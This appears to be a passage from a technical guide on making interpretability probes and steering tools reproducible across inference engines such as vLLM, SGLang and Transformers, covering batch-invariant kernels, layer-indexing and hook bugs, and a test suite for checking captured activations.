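Rounding can also make a mixture-of-experts model diverge by changing which experts it picks. Kimi K2 Thinking picks 8 of 384 experts for each token in each of 60 layers, and in any of those layers the eighth and ninth experts may have nearly equal scores. Swapping them changes the activation much more than rounding alone does. A comparison of two runs should therefore include the differences for the worst tokens as well as the median, and it helps to record which experts the model chose.

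A team comparing activations should run both backends on the same fixed text, because freely generated texts soon stop matching. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) also captures activations from finished answers in a single pass, and says that causal masking makes them identical to those from generation. They are mathematically equal but not bit-for-bit identical, because prefill and decode add numbers in different orders. The difference should rarely affect a probe on a dense 32-layer model like the one in that paper.

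### What repeatable results cost

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up each row in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, this means using one kernel configuration for all batch sizes. For attention, it means splitting the keys into pieces of a fixed size. A normal kernel might divide 1,000 keys into four pieces of 250, and choose a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, so 1,000 keys make three full pieces and one of 232.

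With these kernels in vLLM, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers adopted the kernels and made them faster. Both teams measured the slowdown on Qwen3-8B.

| System | Workload | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, first version | 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 112% (26 to 55 seconds) |
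| vLLM, better attention kernel | The same | 62% (26 to 42 seconds) |
| SGLang, FlashInfer kernels | 256 requests, 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in and out | 24% to 46% |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 kernels | The same | 27% to 36% |
| SGLang, Triton kernels | The same | 45% to 55% |

LMSYS reports that deterministic mode slows inference by an average of 34% with FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3, and compares this with the 62% slowdown reported by Thinking Machines Lab. The workloads differ so much that better kernels may not explain the whole gap. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

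SGLang's developers also had to change how the engine divides long prompts. If a pass holds 8,192 tokens and two 6,000-token prompts arrive, SGLang normally processes all of the first and 2,192 tokens of the second, so where it cuts the second prompt depends on the length of an unrelated one. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

Users turn this mode on with `--enable-deterministic-inference`. In September 2025 it covered only dense models on one or two GPUs. Two GPUs are easy to support because combining their results takes only one addition, and a + b always equals b + a.

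vLLM has a beta version, which users turn on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b among the tested models, so it does cover mixture-of-experts models. It needs an NVIDIA GPU with compute capability 8.0 or higher, and it turns off vLLM's faster all-reduce. The developers' task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, still had prefix caching and speculative decoding under "nice to have".

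The guarantee can also fail on particular hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that generates text with and without speculative decoding and checks that the outputs match. The model processes four tokens per step with speculative decoding and one without it. Even with batch invariance on, the test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, though it passed on other hardware.

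Batch invariance makes one setup repeatable, but it doesn't make vLLM's results match those of Transformers, or a four-GPU run match a single-GPU run. Thinking Machines Lab got identical results from an inference engine and a separate training program, but only by modifying both. Batch invariance also covers only the engine's own kernels, so the results of an SAE or probe added by a plugin can still vary with the batch.

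### Errors that leave the shape intact

Rounding produces small errors. Reading the wrong tensor can produce large ones, and nothing crashes if that tensor also has 4,096 numbers per token.

Layer numbers are easy to get wrong. For a 32-layer model, the Transformers library returns 33 hidden states because the list starts with the embedding, so the residual stream after `layers[16]` is `hidden_states[17]`. A researcher who trains a probe on `hidden_states[16]` and then hooks the output of `layers[16]` is off by one layer.

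In Transformers' Llama code, `hidden_states[32]`, the last entry for a 32-layer model, has already gone through the final normalisation. vLLM's built-in extraction also uses index 32 for the last layer, but is documented to return the vector without that normalisation. The two tensors therefore have the same index and width but different values.

Prompts can also differ. A chat template turns a conversation into a single text, adding special tokens and sometimes a default system message. Many templates include the start-of-text token, and an engine that tokenises the result as an ordinary prompt may add a second one, which shifts every later token by one position. Templates can take options, such as whether the model's thinking mode is on. The examples for *vLLM-lens* switch it off for both capture and steering, so a researcher who trains a probe on those activations has to use the same setting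 later. Passing the same token IDs to both backends, instead of text, rules out these differences.

Probes and steering can become less effective when the text format changes. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied a web agent that sometimes picks page elements that don't exist. Steering with the weights of a probe from layer 17 removed up to 85% of these hallucinations but also turned 7% of valid choices into hallucinations. Rewriting the list of actions from JSON to numbered markdown made both the probe and the steering much less effective. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, however, probes trained on answers with fixed step headings also worked on answers without them.

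Quantising the weights also changes the activations. *DECK* (2026), a study of hallucinations, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 1,000 prompts and answers with 4-bit and 16-bit weights. Cosine similarity between the two sets of activations averaged 0.98 at the last token and last layer. That corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, so the part of the quantised vector at right angles to the original is about a fifth of its length, though the paper calls the change slight. Probes gave matching results on both versions, but the researchers trained a separate probe for each, so this doesn't show that a probe trained on one version works on the other.

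Configuration files could catch some of these errors. With vLLM Hook, researchers choose the heads or compute the steering vector outside vLLM, then load them through a configuration file. The example file from Ko and colleagues gives the model's name, the heads and the token position, but not the model revision, number format or chat template. A team could add these fields and have the software stop at startup if they don't match.

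### How a working probe fails in vLLM

Hooks written for Transformers often contain this line:

```python
h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
```

Since version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers have returned a plain tensor instead of a tuple, and Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The line is a sensible precaution because it handles both formats.

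The same line picks the wrong tensor in vLLM, whose Llama layers return the residual stream in two parts. The first part is named `hidden_states` but holds only the MLP's output, so the probe misses everything earlier blocks wrote to the stream.

The MLP's output usually has a much smaller norm than the full residual stream, so the probe's weighted sum is close to zero and its bias largely determines the result. A lie-detection probe with a bias of −2 would give nearly every answer about a 12% probability of being a lie, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that the model is honest.

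Successful steering with a fixed vector αv doesn't show that the hook reads the right tensor, because adding αv to either tensor gives the right sum. Other interventions do depend on the tensor. If the full activation has a projection of 12 along some direction and the MLP contributed 1 of it, code that removes the direction from `output[0]` leaves 11. Code that scales the steering vector to the length of the activation uses the length of `output[0]` instead and steers too weakly.

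The hook also has to copy the tensor, because vLLM's fused normalisation can overwrite it in the next step.

### A test suite

Before testing the tool, the team should measure the noise floor, which is how much the model's outputs differ because of rounding alone. The team can run the uninstrumented model on the same token IDs in batches of 1 and 32, record the median and largest differences in log-probabilities, and use these numbers as tolerances in later tests.

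| Test | Expected result | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Logits against the reference model | Within the noise floor | Wrong weights, template or model code |
| Tool installed, no intervention | Same tokens as the plain engine | A tool that changes the computation |
| Vector with a strength of zero | No change at all | Faulty write-back, loss of precision |
| Patch a run with its own activations | No change at all | Misaligned rows or positions |
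| Patch in all of another prompt's activations | The other prompt's next-token prediction | Reading only part of the residual stream |
| Very large vector | Clearly different output | A hook that never runs |
| Steered minus unsteered activation | Exactly αv, up to rounding | A vector added twice, or once per GPU |
| Mixed batch against single requests | Within the noise floor | One request affecting another |
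| One GPU against several | Close, but not identical | Partial sums, unsteered GPUs |

*OrigaMI* passed the second test. When no steering program was present, its output matched ordinary vLLM's token for token. Its developers also checked that a published refusal vector had its intended effect and that different programs worked correctly on different requests in one batch. A token-for-token test is fair only if both runs process the same batches or use batch-invariant kernels. Otherwise, near-ties like the one in the Feynman answers will make a correct tool fail.

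No single test in the table is enough. A hook that never runs still passes the zero-vector and self-patch tests, so the large-vector test is also necessary. The zero-vector test should set the steering strength to zero instead of using a vector of zeros, because a tool that rescales the vector to a given length may divide by zero.

The self-patch can't detect a tool that reads and writes the wrong layer, or only the MLP's output, because the two errors cancel. Patching in another prompt's activations is a stricter test. If the tool replaces the residual stream after layer 16 at every position of "The capital of France is" with values from "The capital of Italy is", the later layers receive only Italian values, so the next-token logits must match those of the Italian prompt. A tool that replaces only the MLP's output fails this test, because the rest of the residual stream still comes from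 the French prompt. The comparison works only for the first new token, because later tokens also attend to French keys and values cached in the lower layers.

That test still can't detect a wrong layer number, since the swap would work at any layer. Comparing the captured tensor with every layer of the reference model can:

```python
ids = tokenizer("The capital of France is")["input_ids"]
with torch.no_grad():
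    states = hf_model(torch.tensor([ids], device=hf_model.device),
                      output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states

for k, h in enumerate(states):
    h = h[0].float().cpu()
    error = (captured.float() - h).norm(dim=-1) / h.norm(dim=-1)
    print(k, error.median().item())
```

`captured` holds the rows that the tool saved in vLLM for the same token IDs. If the tool read the residual stream after `layers[16]`, the error should be smallest at k = 17. If the error is large at every k, the tool probably captured something else.

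A team can base its mixed-batch test on LMSYS's determinism tests, which run one prompt in batches of different sizes, combine short and long prompts, and use prompts that share the beginning of a long text. In 50 trials of the shared-prefix test, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and its deterministic mode produced one. The team can reuse these batches, steering some requests and capturing activations from others. The batches should include a prompt long enough for the engine to split, and the shared prefixes will show whether steered values leak through the cache.

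When the model runs on several GPUs, the test should also compare every GPU's copy of the residual stream after the all-reduce, since a difference shows that the tool failed to apply the steering on at least one GPU.

nnterp runs a few checks of this kind each time it loads a model. It tests the shapes of module outputs, whether attention weights sum to 1, whether interventions change the output and whether skipping a layer preserves causality. Dumas says these checks caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. He also describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees, and says that subtle errors in attention hooks or module names may get through.

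### Is it rounding or a bug?

When two backends disagree slightly, running both in 32-bit precision usually shows why. The 32-bit format has 16 more significant bits than bfloat16, so rounding errors shrink by a factor of up to 65,000, while a coding error stays the same size. TransformerLens's mistake with StarCoder2 shifted log-probabilities by only 0.03, which bfloat16 rounding could easily hide but which would stand out in 32-bit precision.

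For this check, NVIDIA's TF32 setting, which shortens 32-bit numbers to speed up multiplication, has to be off. FlashAttention doesn't support 32-bit numbers, so the engine will use a different attention kernel, and the check will test the model code but not the kernel the team will use in practice.

Some disagreements come from what the software reports. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user found large gaps between the two programs' outputs and many vLLM logits at minus infinity. Sampling filters may have caused the infinities, since they exclude unlikely tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity. Rounding can't explain them, because the true values were well within the range of the number format. Log-probabilities are comparable only if both programs calculate them before applying sampling filters.

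If the disagreement is real, comparing the runs layer by layer shows where it begins. A user in *Customized Model Generation Verification* had modified Qwen2, got very different text from vLLM and Transformers, and couldn't find the bug by reading the code. At the time, vLLM had no built-in way to return each layer's hidden states. With vLLM's newer extraction feature or vLLM-Lens, the user could look for the first layer where the error rises well above the noise floor.

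For the largest models, a Transformers reference may not fit on the team's hardware or may run too slowly. The team can still run the tests that compare the engine with itself. It can also capture the residual stream after the last layer, apply the final normalisation and unembedding matrix, and compare the result with the engine's own logits. The two would differ if the captured stream were only a partial sum or lacked an MLP output.

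A tiny model with random weights, like the one TransformerLens's maintainers used for Laguna, is enough to test indexing code, but it can't reveal problems that depend on the real weights, such as near-ties between experts. *Interpreto* (2025), an explanation library built partly on NNsight, also runs sanity checks on models its developers built by hand. A developer could set the weights of such a model so that only neuron 394 affects the output, and would then know the correct result of every patch in advance.
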